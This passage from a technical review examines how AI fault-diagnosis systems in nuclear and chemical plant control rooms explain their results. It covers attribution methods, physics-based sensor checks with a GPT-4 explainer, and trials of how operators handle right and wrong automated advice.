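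Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, accept both ways of calculating attributions, for different purposes. Replacing a measurement's value without regard to the other measurements shows what the model uses, while filling in values consistent with the others shows which measurements carry information about the outcome. Operators checking a diagnosis mostly need to know what the model used, so the first method seems better for a control room, provided engineers have checked how the model behaves on the unrealistic combinations of measurements this method can create.

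The ranking itself can also mislead. In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) constructed classifiers in which a variable that logically has no bearing on the output gets a larger share than one that does. With Letoffe, they later argued that the usual definition of v(S) is at fault, and proposed others that avoid the problem while keeping the averaging. Their examples are small and artificial. It is unknown how often such errors occur in a plant model, but they are a good reason not to treat the top-ranked variable as proven.

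Kumar and colleagues also object that the numbers do not meet people's needs for explanation, and this objection applies however the formula is changed. Knowing that a level sensor has a share of 0.6 doesn't tell an operator what to do about it, and can at most suggest what to check next.

### Comparing flagged variables with the procedure

As a check, a display can compare the flagged variables with the entry symptoms of the relevant procedure, the conditions under which operators should start using it. Koo and colleagues made this comparison for one case. They gave an ordinary network all 41 variables, and its attribution highlighted two that the procedure for the diagnosed event doesn't mention.

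They then built twelve smaller networks, each using only the variables from one procedure, and another to combine their results. Accuracy was practically the same, at 94.4% against 94.2%, and every variable on the display now belonged to the procedure. Operators may well find this easier to follow. But the design guarantees this agreement even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the agreement no longer helps to check the diagnosis.

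Even when the comparison can fail, it is weak evidence of whether a diagnosis is right. In the tube-leak example from Shin and colleagues, none of the top three systems before filtering appeared in the procedure's entry symptoms, yet the diagnosis was correct. The network had used other variables that separate the event from the 14 others. An operator who treated every mismatch as a misdiagnosis would have rejected a correct answer. A match is also weak evidence, because several events can share the same symptom.

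Cho and Lee (2026) designed a better version at UNIST, described in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, and presented it in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. Their display has a true/false table that shows whether the plant currently meets each of the procedure's entry conditions for the diagnosed event, and operators can click to see the measured values and setpoints. This check doesn't depend on the network's reasons for its diagnosis. If the network reports a tube leak and most of the conditions for one are false, the operator has a concrete reason to doubt the diagnosis.

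Even so, a faulty sensor can make a condition appear true when it is not. A condition that is false may also become true later, since the network is supposed to detect some events before the alarms do. Cho and Lee have built the table but have not tested it with operators.

### Rerunning the diagnosis without a variable

A second check is to remove the flagged variable and rerun the diagnosis. If the result changes, the diagnosis depended on that variable, and the operator should confirm the reading by other means before acting. If the result stays the same, other variables also support the diagnosis, although they could all be misleading in the same way.

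Rerunning a diagnosis model without one of its inputs could expose a misleading reading, such as the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island. If a model had diagnosed an overfilled system mainly from that level, removing the level from its inputs might have changed the diagnosis to a leak.

Shin and colleagues did something similar offline to test their attribution method. They replaced the most relevant variables with normal values, one after another up to ten, and measured how fast the model's performance fell. They summarised each test as the area under the performance curve, where 10 would mean no loss. LRP scored 9.38, against 9.60 and 9.96 for two other methods, so it was the best of the three at finding variables that the model needed.

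But 9.38 out of 10 still means that the model kept about 94% of its performance on average as its most important inputs were removed. The loss was small because many of the 391 variables carry overlapping information. An operator who removed a single variable would therefore usually see no change. With the two redundant level sensors, removing either one leaves the full 0.8, and only removing both shows that the diagnosis depends on the level. A useful rerun would have to remove whole groups of related sensors.

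The substitute value may also create a combination absent from the network's training data, such as a normal level with rapidly falling pressure, and the network's output could then be arbitrary. A separate model trained without the level sensors would avoid this, but one such model would have to be built and maintained for each important group of sensors.

Using the rerun as a tool for operators is only a proposal. Cho and Lee's display does not include it, and the offline test measured attribution quality, not whether the rerun exposes misdiagnoses.

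### Automatic warnings of a misdiagnosis

Shin and Lee trained a second model to judge the diagnosis network's attribution scores, rather than having people compare them. They assumed that correct diagnoses of the same event have similar attribution patterns and that misdiagnoses don't. To get examples of bad patterns, they calculated the attribution scores for the network's second-best diagnosis and labelled them as wrong.

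On the noisy test data, the network made 5,755 misdiagnoses. The second model marked 5,068 of them (88%) as untrustworthy and missed the other 687. It also marked 3.15% of the correct diagnoses as untrustworthy. *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (Shin, Bae and Lee, 2025), a later journal article from the same group, reports that about 80% of misdiagnoses were detected.

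Such a warning is less useful when the network is rarely wrong, because a larger share of the warnings are false. In the noisy test, about 14% of diagnoses were wrong and about 82% of the warnings were justified. If the network were wrong only once in 50 diagnoses and the detection rates stayed the same, 20 of every 1,000 diagnoses would be wrong. About 18 of these would trigger a warning, but so would about 31 of the 980 correct ones, so almost two warnings in three would be false. At the 99.98% accuracy of the 2025 model, more than 99% of warnings would be false.

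Shin, Bae and Lee call their method "an independent verification mechanism", but its second model works from the first model's internal calculations and the same sensor readings. A bad sensor that produces a plausible pattern could therefore cause errors in both models, so the method is not independent in the sense that safety engineers use for protection layers.

Kim and colleagues' method detects misdiagnoses without variable attribution. If the first stage of their network picks the wrong procedure, the second stage has only wrong sub-procedures to choose from, and its scores tend to drop or waver. Three simple rules detect this. They caught 7 of 33 misdiagnoses in one version of the network and 13 of 16 in the other, without rejecting any correct diagnosis. The 26 they missed in the first version had steady scores. After each detection, the program excluded the top procedure and reran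 the diagnosis with the second-best, keeping all the variables. The second-best procedure was right in 6 of the 7 cases from the first version and all 13 from the second.

### The 2026 display and a test with students

The true/false table is one panel of a screen that Cho and Lee designed for a commercial plant's control system. It also shows the diagnosis, the estimated time left until a trip, and a diagram that colours systems red, orange or yellow according to their contribution. Their example is a rising water level in the condenser's hotwell, where condensed steam collects. They want operators to weigh several candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence level, because symptoms overlap and the models can behave unpredictably outside their training data.

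The layout doesn't quite meet that aim. A yellow panel shows only the top diagnosis, and operators must click to see the alternatives. Under time pressure, many would probably never open the list. Sensor check results appear only when there is a fault, so an empty space could mean either that the sensors are healthy or that the checking program has stopped. Both problems would be easy to fix, and the planned simulator trials with operators might reveal others.

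So far, the group's tests with people have used a different system. Kang and Lee (2024), in *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*, compared paper procedures with a computerised guide to the first steps after a reactor trip. The guide shows only the steps that need action and then gives an AI diagnosis. The 17 participants were nuclear engineering students, of whom eight used the guide and nine used paper.

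Students with the guide finished the initial response in 2 minutes 47 seconds on average, compared with 15 minutes 21 seconds for students using paper. They left out one step in total, while the paper group left out five, and they rated their workload much lower. Two students in the paper group and none in the guide group misdiagnosed the accident, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If two of the 17 students were going to misdiagnose it regardless of the system, both would be in the paper group about one time in four.

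The time saving is too large to dismiss, but much of it probably comes from skipping steps that needed no action, which does not require a neural network. The students saw no attribution display, and Kang and Lee report no trial in which the guide's diagnosis was wrong. Participants worried that the guide could weaken their overall grasp of the situation, which they would need to take over if it failed.

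## Argonne's sensor-fault diagnosis: checking the variables a model relies on

A high-relevance flag may indicate a broken sensor, so operators need a way to check the sensors behind the flagged variables, preferably one faster than sending a technician to each.

PRO-AID, a program from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, checks sensors against one another using physics equations for mass, energy and the behaviour of pumps and heat exchangers. It then works out which sensor or component could explain a disagreement. In 2024 the laboratory published a test on a loop of liquid sodium, in which a large language model put the results into words.

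### One pipe, three meters

Suppose a pump feeds a pipe that splits into two branches. The true flows are 100 in the main pipe and 60 and 40 in the branches. Each pipe has a meter, and the main one wrongly reads 110. Water doesn't disappear at the junction, so the flow in should equal the flow out:

residual 1 = 110 − 60 − 40 = 10

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value that physics or a model predicts. It should be close to zero in a healthy plant. The check is possible because the branch meters supply a second value for the main flow. Engineers call this analytical redundancy.

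This residual reveals a fault without locating it. The main meter may read 10 too high, a branch meter may read 10 too low, or the pipe may be leaking. A second relation, independent of the branch meters, narrows this down. The pump's curve links the pressure it adds to the flow through it, and here the measured pressure rise corresponds to a flow of 100:

residual 2 = 110 − 100 = 10

| Single fault | Disturbs the mass balance | Disturbs the pump curve |
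|---|---|---|
| Main meter | Yes | Yes |
| First branch meter | Yes | No |
| Second branch meter | Yes | No |
| Leak between the meters | Yes | No |
| Worn pump or faulty pressure sensor | No | Yes |

If there is just one fault, the diagnosis is a faulty main meter, because no other single fault disturbs both. A worn pump and a bad branch meter together could produce the same pattern.

Each row is the signature of a fault. A fault is detectable if it disturbs at least one residual, as all of these do. *Isolability* is harder to achieve. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) defines one fault as isolable from another if some residual responds to the first but not to the second. By this definition, a fault in the main meter is isolable from a fault in a branch meter, but branch-meter faults are not isolable from each other or from a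 leak. The plant needs another sensor or another relation to isolate them, because more data from the same three meters won't help.

The definition also does not guarantee that a sensor is working when a residual that depends on it stays near zero. When a branch meter fails, only the mass-balance residual responds, and it would also respond if the main meter failed. The program can rule out a fault in the main meter only because the pump-curve residual stays near zero, which is good evidence only if that residual is sensitive enough to such a fault.

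For example, suppose each meter has a typical error of 2 and the pump curve predicts the flow with a typical error of 8. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 3.5 for the mass balance and 8.2 for the pump curve. The same residual of 10 is then 2.9 times the typical error for the mass balance but only 1.2 times for the pump curve. If the program ignores residuals below 2.5 times the typical error, it flags only the mass balance. It then diagnoses a faulty branch meter or a leak and rules out the meter that is actually wrong.

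### The test on the sodium loop

Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL) has a purification system that cools sodium almost to its freezing point, so impurities come out of solution and stick to a steel mesh. A heat exchanger called the economizer uses the outgoing sodium to cool the incoming sodium. The thermocouples measure temperature on the outside of the pipes, not in the sodium.

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe one experiment on this system. METL's operators added 10°C to the output of TC 117, the thermocouple at the economizer's hot-side outlet. About a minute later, five residuals had moved far enough from zero to count as faults. The delay comes from a statistical test that keeps ordinary noise from triggering a diagnosis. The pattern correctly matched only one fault, a failed TC 117.

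The method can single out one thermocouple because PRO-AID calculates the economizer's heat transfer in several ways. One version uses all four surrounding thermocouples. Others replace one thermocouple with a virtual sensor, a value calculated from the remaining readings and the laws of physics. A bad TC 117 disturbs every version that uses it, directly or through a virtual sensor. In the published output, the versions that replace each of the other three thermocouples were all disturbed. Residual 4 was not, so it is presumably the version that replaces TC 117.

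This resembles rerunning a diagnosis without a flagged variable, but PRO-AID substitutes the value that the rest of the loop implies. That is better than inserting normal values, as the UNIST researchers did, because normal values may not fit a disturbed plant.

One large jump in one sensor is very little evidence of reliability, though. The experiment did not include a slow drift, a damaged component or two faults at once, and a single run is not enough to estimate the rate of false or missed diagnoses.

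### What a real plant's sensors can distinguish

An earlier study from the laboratory covers the method's limits in more detail. In *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues applied the method to a working reactor's high-pressure feedwater system, which preheats water on its way to the steam generators. The system has four heaters, three feed pumps and three drain pumps, and the plant had installed only a limited set of sensors.

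The researchers used virtual flow sensors to model two of the four heaters, but they had too few measurements to model the other two or any of the feed pumps. Each drain pump had only one residual, so a pump fault looked the same as a fault in any of its three sensors.

Nguyen and colleagues list 19 possible faults in the two modelled heaters and their sensors. All are detectable, but only seven have a unique signature. The researchers added 3°C to individual temperature readings in the recorded data. PRO-AID identified the faulty sensor when the error was at an inlet, because both heaters draw from the same pipe and their inlet temperatures should match. The outlet temperatures have no such relation, so PRO-AID could only narrow an outlet fault to three sensors.

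The data also contained a real problem. After a startup, the heat-transfer residuals of both heaters moved away from zero, which meant that either both heaters had lost performance or the sensor for total feedwater flow was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues thought the heaters were more likely, since a flow sensor was unlikely to drift for 17 days and then settle. The plant operator confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally, but the exact cause was still unknown. The detection succeeded, but the case also shows that the explanation with the fewest faults, here a single faulty sensor, is not always the right one.

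More sensors would settle such cases. Vilim's *Process-Constrained Data Analytics for Sensor Assignment and Calibration* (2022) presents software that finds the cheapest set of sensors for diagnosing a given list of faults. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML High-Pressure Feedwater System*, calculating this set is easier than installing the sensors in existing reactors, where the obstacle is the cost of running cables to them.

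The physics models are also limited because their balance equations assume nearly steady conditions, so a rapid change in the plant could disturb the residuals without any fault. This assumption suits the slow degradation the study targeted, but not the first minutes of an accident. Engineers must also fit parts of each model to data from a plant they believe to be healthy. Before testing their simulated sensor faults, Nguyen and colleagues reset the residuals to remove the effect of the real heater problem. This made sense for the experiment, but the same reset in daily operation would hide the fault.

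Argonne says PRO-AID now recalibrates itself during operation and automatically removes failed sensors from its calculations. Both features help keep it running, but recalibration could mask a slowly developing fault. If the program removed the wrong one of three suspect sensors, it would also keep using the faulty one in its calculations.

### Reasoning compared with attribution

PRO-AID infers a fault from which residuals are disturbed and which are not, so a list of those residuals gives the actual basis for the diagnosis. An engineer can repeat each step by hand, and if a step fails, the diagnosis fails too. Attribution methods such as Shapley values are applied after a network has given its answer, and their results do not change it.

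Two of these methods can also give different explanations for the same answer. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to one network that diagnoses faults in a simulated chemical plant. The two methods mostly marked the same variables, but in some cases SHAP came closer to the root cause. The researchers could judge this because they knew the process and the fault, but an operator facing an unknown fault could not.

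An explanation that faithfully shows the reasoning can still support a wrong diagnosis. In the pipe example with the uncertain pump curve, PRO-AID's method would explain exactly why it had judged the faulty meter to be sound. But the explanation would mention the pump curve, so an engineer who knew the pump was worn could challenge the diagnosis. An attribution score would give the engineer much less basis for a challenge.

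The drawback of residuals is that they exist only where engineers have both equations and sensors, whereas a network can learn patterns that nobody has written an equation for. It seems sensible to let the network propose a diagnosis and use residuals to check its most important inputs.

### What the language model adds

The METL test used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its language model. A Python program called the symbolic engine stored the links between sensors, components, faults and residuals, and selected what to include in the model's input. Operators could ask for the current fault, request an analysis of one sensor's data or type their own questions.

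GPT-4's first reply correctly named TC 117 and listed the disturbed residuals with their sensors. A fixed template could have printed the same list. The reply also gave two residuals with different sensors the same name, probably by mistake.

A language model can do more than a template with free-form questions, but GPT-4's answers to them were weaker. When asked why the other faults had been ruled out, GPT-4 replied that they would have disturbed different residuals. It listed seven of the eight other faults but not F5, so an operator could not tell whether PRO-AID had ruled out F5 or GPT-4 had omitted it. The reply also did not name the residual that distinguished TC 117 from its neighbours, which would have let an operator check the explanation.

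GPT-4's answer to the third kind of question was contradictory. It described the readings from TC 119, a healthy sensor, as increasingly inconsistent, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count the answer as correct, although only its conclusion is.

The symbolic engine controls GPT-4's input but not its output, so it can't ensure that explanations are based only on the data and models. Argonne's press release, as carried by Silicon UK, claims that it does. The paper, by contrast, warns that developers must constrain the language model to keep it from spreading inaccurate information.

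Models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still make some. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into explanations of decisions about credit, jobs and education. The best model stated the direction of a variable's influence correctly in 98.6% of cases, and the two smallest in 71% and 76%. Each explanation covered three variables, so if errors are independent, the best model would get at least one direction wrong in about 4% of explanations.

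Of the direction errors, 86% presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The equivalent error in a control room would present a reading that counts against the diagnosis as evidence for it. Operators would find this hard to notice because the text would sound more convincing than a correct explanation.

Letting the language model change the diagnosis is riskier still. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested seven recent models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. A conventional classifier was right in 83.3% of cases. The language models averaged 64.7% alone and 77.4% when they also saw the classifier's answer. In 295 cases, the classifier was right and the language model was initially wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. Instructing the models to weigh both sources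 did not help. Kim chose a classifier that made enough errors to study, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

The remedy is to finalize the diagnosis before passing it to the language model. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a design that does this for rotating machines, in which the language model only writes the report. Argonne's paper describes the GPT-4 agent as deducing the diagnosis by logical reasoning, but doesn't make clear whether GPT-4 copied PRO-AID's result or matched the residuals to a fault itself.

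Software can also check the finished text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the variables' values, directions and ranks from an explanation, and the system compares them with the original table. A similar check on PRO-AID's replies would have to look for omissions as well as errors, or it would not catch the missing F5. For known fault signatures, engineers could avoid most of the problem by reviewing the explanations in advance and showing PRO-AID's own table beside them.

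Some questions should not go to the language model. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) gives the example of an operator asking GPT-4o whether it is safe to increase reactor power. The answer cannot be determined from any list of sensor residuals, and official advice is against leaving such safety decisions to language models.

Argonne reports that it has also used PRO-AID on data from two American utilities and in simulator studies with nuclear plant operators. It gives no figures for how well the program performed or for how often the language model's wording matched the diagnosis.

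### Applying the check to flagged variables

A control-room display could show the result of the sensor check next to each high-relevance variable. Four results are possible.

| Sensor check | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Consistent | The reading agrees with the others, within the accuracy of the model |
| Faulty | The diagnosis needs a rerun without this sensor |
| One of several suspects | The diagnosis is unconfirmed until someone checks the suspects |
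| No check available | The reading has no support from other sensors |

A variable that no residual covers needs its own symbol. Cho and Lee's display shows sensor checks only when there is a fault, so an unchecked variable would look the same as one that had passed.

Readings can be "consistent" and still be wrong. If a technician had calibrated all three meters in the pipe example against the same faulty reference, the meters might read 110, 66 and 44. Those readings would satisfy the mass balance exactly, and only the pump curve could reveal the error.

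Accurate readings can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. For instance, the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island might well have passed every sensor check.

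## Control-room trials: what people do with right and wrong advice

Sensor checks and explanations protect a plant only if operators use them, and an operator can still accept a wrong diagnosis or reject a right one. Researchers have studied how people respond to automated advice by recording their decisions in simulated control rooms. The most relevant trials used a simulated formaldehyde plant, where an AI adviser made participants faster. But the researchers did not deliberately give participants wrong advice, so most of the evidence on how people handle it comes from other fields.

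### A formaldehyde plant with four levels of support

Maria Chiara Leva of Technological University Dublin and colleagues in Ireland, Italy and Denmark ran the trials. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their mean age was 25. Each participant handled three faults:

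- **Tank pressure:** The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- **Nitrogen supply:** The main supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and adjust the pump power in the meantime to maintain the tank pressure.
- **Cooling:** Cooling water fails in the heat recovery section, and many alarms go off together. Nobody can repair this from the control room, so the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator works on it.

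One group had no added support. Another had prioritised alarms, with the less important ones filtered out. The remaining groups had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of these also had an AI adviser. The adviser detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and listed a few recovery steps suited to the situation.

The adviser mainly made participants faster. In the two tank faults, participants with the adviser reacted and recovered sooner than those who had everything except the adviser, and they had fewer alarms to deal with. In the nitrogen fault, they also set the pump more accurately and ended with less severe consequences. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the three faults.

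### The adviser in an alarm flood

The cooling fault was much harder than the others. Amazu and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network and a logistic regression to the simulator logs and used both to estimate each group's chance of success.

| Support | Nitrogen fault, network | Nitrogen fault, regression | Cooling fault, network | Cooling fault, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
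| Prioritised alarms | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Alarms and on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| Alarms, procedures and AI adviser | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the cooling fault, the network ranks the adviser group below both groups that had prioritised alarms but no adviser, while the regression ranks it first. The regression codes the type of support as a single number from 1 to 4, which favours a steady rise from each level to the next and can hide a dip.

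The groups were too small to show whether the adviser improved success. After exclusions, the adviser group and the group closest to it had 21 people each, so the gap between 36% and 31% is about one person. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the adviser raises the success rate from 35% to about 77%.

An alarm flood is hard to handle because one fault disturbs many variables, and each sets off its own alarm when it passes its limit. Alarms for the cause and for its consequences arrive mixed together. As an invented example, if 60 alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes ten seconds to read and acknowledge, the operator has no time left for diagnosis, and any advice adds to the reading. Prioritisation reduces the reading, which may be why participants with prioritised alarms failed significantly less often in the cooling fault than those without.

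Software could also try to recognise an overloaded operator. The Bayesian network correctly classified 89.5% of runs as successes or failures, using logged behaviour such as response times and the number of screens opened. That accuracy is less impressive given that always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time. The strongest predictor was the number of alarms over the whole run, which includes any alarms that the failure itself caused.

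### Trials in which following the advice was always best

The adviser also recommended exact control settings. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) treated these settings as optimal in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* and measured performance partly by how closely participants followed them. The 47 participants were students with limited knowledge of control rooms.

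If the advice is always right, checking it can only slow people down. One participant who compared the advice with the on-screen procedures recovered more slowly, and had more alarms and worse consequences, than another who relied on the adviser alone. A comparison of two people proves little, but people who don't check will tend to do better in a trial of this kind.

The adviser's effect on situation awareness, an operator's understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next, is unclear. Abbas and colleagues report lower scores with the adviser in their results and discussion, but higher scores in their abstract and conclusion. Their statements about overall performance also conflict. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), a related paper on the same adviser, found better performance and lower mental workload, but warned that situation awareness may fall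 as operators become too dependent on the system.

Physical measurements do not resolve this. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared 21 people who had the adviser with 20 who did not. Pupils were 5–9% smaller with the adviser, a sign of lower mental effort, while differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating were not statistically significant. Lower effort could mean that the adviser removed needless work, or that people had stopped checking. The study draws on the same published dataset as Abbas and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

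### Four outcomes and a misleading average

A diagnosis can be right or wrong, and an operator can accept or reject it. A trial needs to count all four outcomes, because good average performance can hide poor handling of wrong advice.

As an invented example, suppose that operators without advice diagnose 80 of 100 faults correctly, and that no type of fault is harder for them than another. A model is then installed that diagnoses 90 of the 100 correctly. The operators respond to it as follows:

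| Model's diagnosis | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right (90 faults) | 86 correct decisions | 4 errors |
| Wrong (10 faults) | 6 errors | 4 correct decisions |

The operators now get 90 faults right instead of 80, so the average has improved. But without advice they would have diagnosed eight of the ten faults that the model gets wrong, and now they diagnose only four. (The table assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis goes on to find the right one, which is generous.)

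Whether the plant is safer depends on which errors do more harm. Without the model, operators make 18 errors on the faults that it would get right and 2 on the others. With it, they make 4 and 6. If an error on one of the model's ten difficult faults does k times as much harm as any other error, the total harm is equal when

18 + 2k = 4 + 6k, so k = 3.5

Above 3.5, the plant is worse off with the model. This can happen because a model is most likely to fail on unfamiliar faults, and engineers may have prepared less protection against those.

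The benefit also depends on the model staying accurate. If drift made the model less accurate but operators kept accepting its right and wrong diagnoses at the same rates as before, the average would fall below the original 80% once the model was right less than 72% of the time.

Neither the formaldehyde trials nor a 2012 nuclear trial summarised by Abbas and colleagues gives figures for the table's bottom row. In the nuclear trial, a support system reduced errors by 25% among 32 graduate students choosing procedures for abnormal events. The UNIST group's test with students also had no wrong diagnoses.

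Even a count of people's errors doesn't show whether they relied on a system's advice. In *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance*, participants looked for faulty parts such as a sensor or a battery. Fifteen people with an AI diagnosis system replaced seven healthy parts in total, while another 15 with a fault-tree system replaced three. The difference could be due to chance. To learn anything about reliance, a researcher would also have to know whether the system had recommended each needless replacement.

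### How often people follow wrong advice

Other fields have tested wrong advice directly. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012) reports an experiment on a military command task. Participants made 50 decisions without help, then 50 with advice that was always right. In the next 200 decisions the advice was wrong 40 times, and participants knew only that it was highly but not perfectly reliable. This let researchers measure how each person handled both right and wrong advice.

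*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an object, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The study counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, which occurred in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The measure leaves out people who had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, and people who missed something because the AI did not mention it.

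*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites older experiments with much higher rates, in which people with very reliable but imperfect aids did worse than people without any. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong instructions almost every time. The same paper cites reviews in which wrong AI advice made incorrect decisions only 26% more likely. These results vary too much for anyone to use a figure from another field in a plant's risk assessment.

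The type of participant seems to explain part of the range. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. All four without the bias used experts on tasks like their own work, and where studies did find bias among such experts, it was much weaker. Licensed operators might therefore resist wrong advice better than students do, but a short experiment cannot show how they would behave after years of nearly always correct advice.

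### Why people stop checking

Checking a model's diagnoses takes attention, which is limited. If an operator has checked the last hundred diagnoses and all of them were right, another check looks like wasted effort, especially when alarms are waiting. The operator gradually checks less, which human-factors researchers call complacency. This does no harm while the model is right, but when the model is wrong, the operator is less likely to notice.

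*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traced complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip verification most when their mental workload is high. An adviser is therefore most likely to mislead operators during an alarm flood, which is also when they have the strongest reason to want its help.

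*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' decisions, notes that earlier experiments disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. According to work from 1992 that it cites, people tend to follow automation when they trust it more than their own judgement.

That balance can shift over a career, since people lose skills they do not use. An operator who no longer diagnoses faults unaided will have less reason to trust their own judgement and will be less able to catch the model's errors. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes a study in which students who practised with generative AI later scored 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Those students were learning something new, so the result applies more to trainee operators than to experienced ones. The formaldehyde trials were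 too short to measure any loss of skill, with three runs of 15–18 minutes per person.

### Explanations can persuade or help with checking

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an application designed at Idaho National Laboratory to diagnose problems in a nuclear plant's circulating water system, such as fouling in the condenser's water boxes. The circulating water system is not safety-related. The application shows the diagnosis, trends in the measurements and information about how the model reached its result.

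The laboratory showed a simplified version of the application to 32 users with different levels of machine-learning expertise and surveyed them at a 2023 nuclear conference. Their response was positive. Respondents would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm if the application gave them enough information to trust the recommendation.

The survey measured willingness to trust, which is useful only if the model is right. It did not test whether the explanations helped anyone notice a wrong recommendation. Walker and colleagues propose a further study comparing people's decisions with and without the model's advice, which would be more informative, provided that some of the advice is wrong. A later review from the laboratory, *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, covers explainability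 and trust and identifies gaps in the research, but it is not an experiment.

Research in other fields, summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), has found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A detailed explanation may simply make a model look competent, but it helps people catch errors if it directs them to something they can check quickly.

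Of the displays described earlier, the list of high-relevance variables shows operators what influenced the model, but they may have to diagnose the fault themselves to judge whether the model's diagnosis follows from those variables. Cho and Lee's true/false table of entry conditions is quicker to use, because an operator can compare each condition with a gauge. The independent sensor checks would help in the same way. On this evidence, the table and the sensor checks should both be more useful against wrong advice than an attribution chart alone, although no trial with operators has compared them.

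### Asking for the operator's diagnosis first

One remedy is to hide the model's diagnosis until operators have entered their own. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Operators also keep practising diagnosis, and staff can compare the two diagnoses.

In the invented example, the operators and the model would both make the right diagnosis for 72 of 100 faults. Both would be wrong on two, possibly naming the same wrong fault. When they agreed, they would therefore be right at least 97% of the time. They would disagree on 26 to 28 faults, and the operators would know to investigate those further. The calculation assumes that operators are no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong, but a misleading measurement, such as the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island, could lead both to the wrong diagnosis.

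Delaying advice can make it less helpful, however. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a randomised trial published in 2015, family doctors diagnosed nine simulated patients with early suggestions, late suggestions or none. The early suggestions improved their accuracy. A plausible reason is that people who have already settled on a diagnosis look mainly for evidence that supports it, so good advice comes too late to help.

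The two findings can both be true, since early advice helps when it is right, and operators who form their own opinion first do better when the advice is wrong. It would make sense for a plant to require the operator's own diagnosis when there is time, and always before anyone overrides a safeguard. In a fast-moving event, symptom-based procedures let operators act before they or the system have a diagnosis.

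### Showing doubt and making disagreement easy

The formaldehyde adviser used a neural network to calculate an exact control setting and a separate probabilistic model to calculate a range. To show uncertainty, it displayed only the range when the exact setting fell outside it. Idaho's researchers worked on measuring how far new data lie from the training data, which could warn users about an unfamiliar fault. Neither group tested whether its method helped people catch more errors.

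Displays could also show evidence against the diagnosis. An easy way to do this would be to restore the negative contributions that Shin and colleagues left out of their attribution display. In the power-grid study *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, participants had a second console that ran a simulation in "study mode", separate from the simulated live grid. A similar console in a plant would let operators test a recommendation before acting on it.

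Better evidence supports making it easier to disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If accepting a diagnosis takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, the display encourages acceptance. Rejecting should be at least as easy as accepting, and operators can write the reason after the event.

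### A second person and planted errors

Control rooms often have more than one operator, so a colleague could check the diagnosis. The plant trials above tested people individually, so they do not show how well this works, but the benefit clearly depends on the two people judging independently. Suppose each person misses 1 in 5 of the model's errors, as in the earlier calculation. Two people who judge independently would both miss only 1 in 25. If the colleague first sees the model's diagnosis and the operator's approval, and catches only half of the errors the operator missed, the pair misses 1 in 10. The second person should therefore look at the plant data before seeing the diagnosis.

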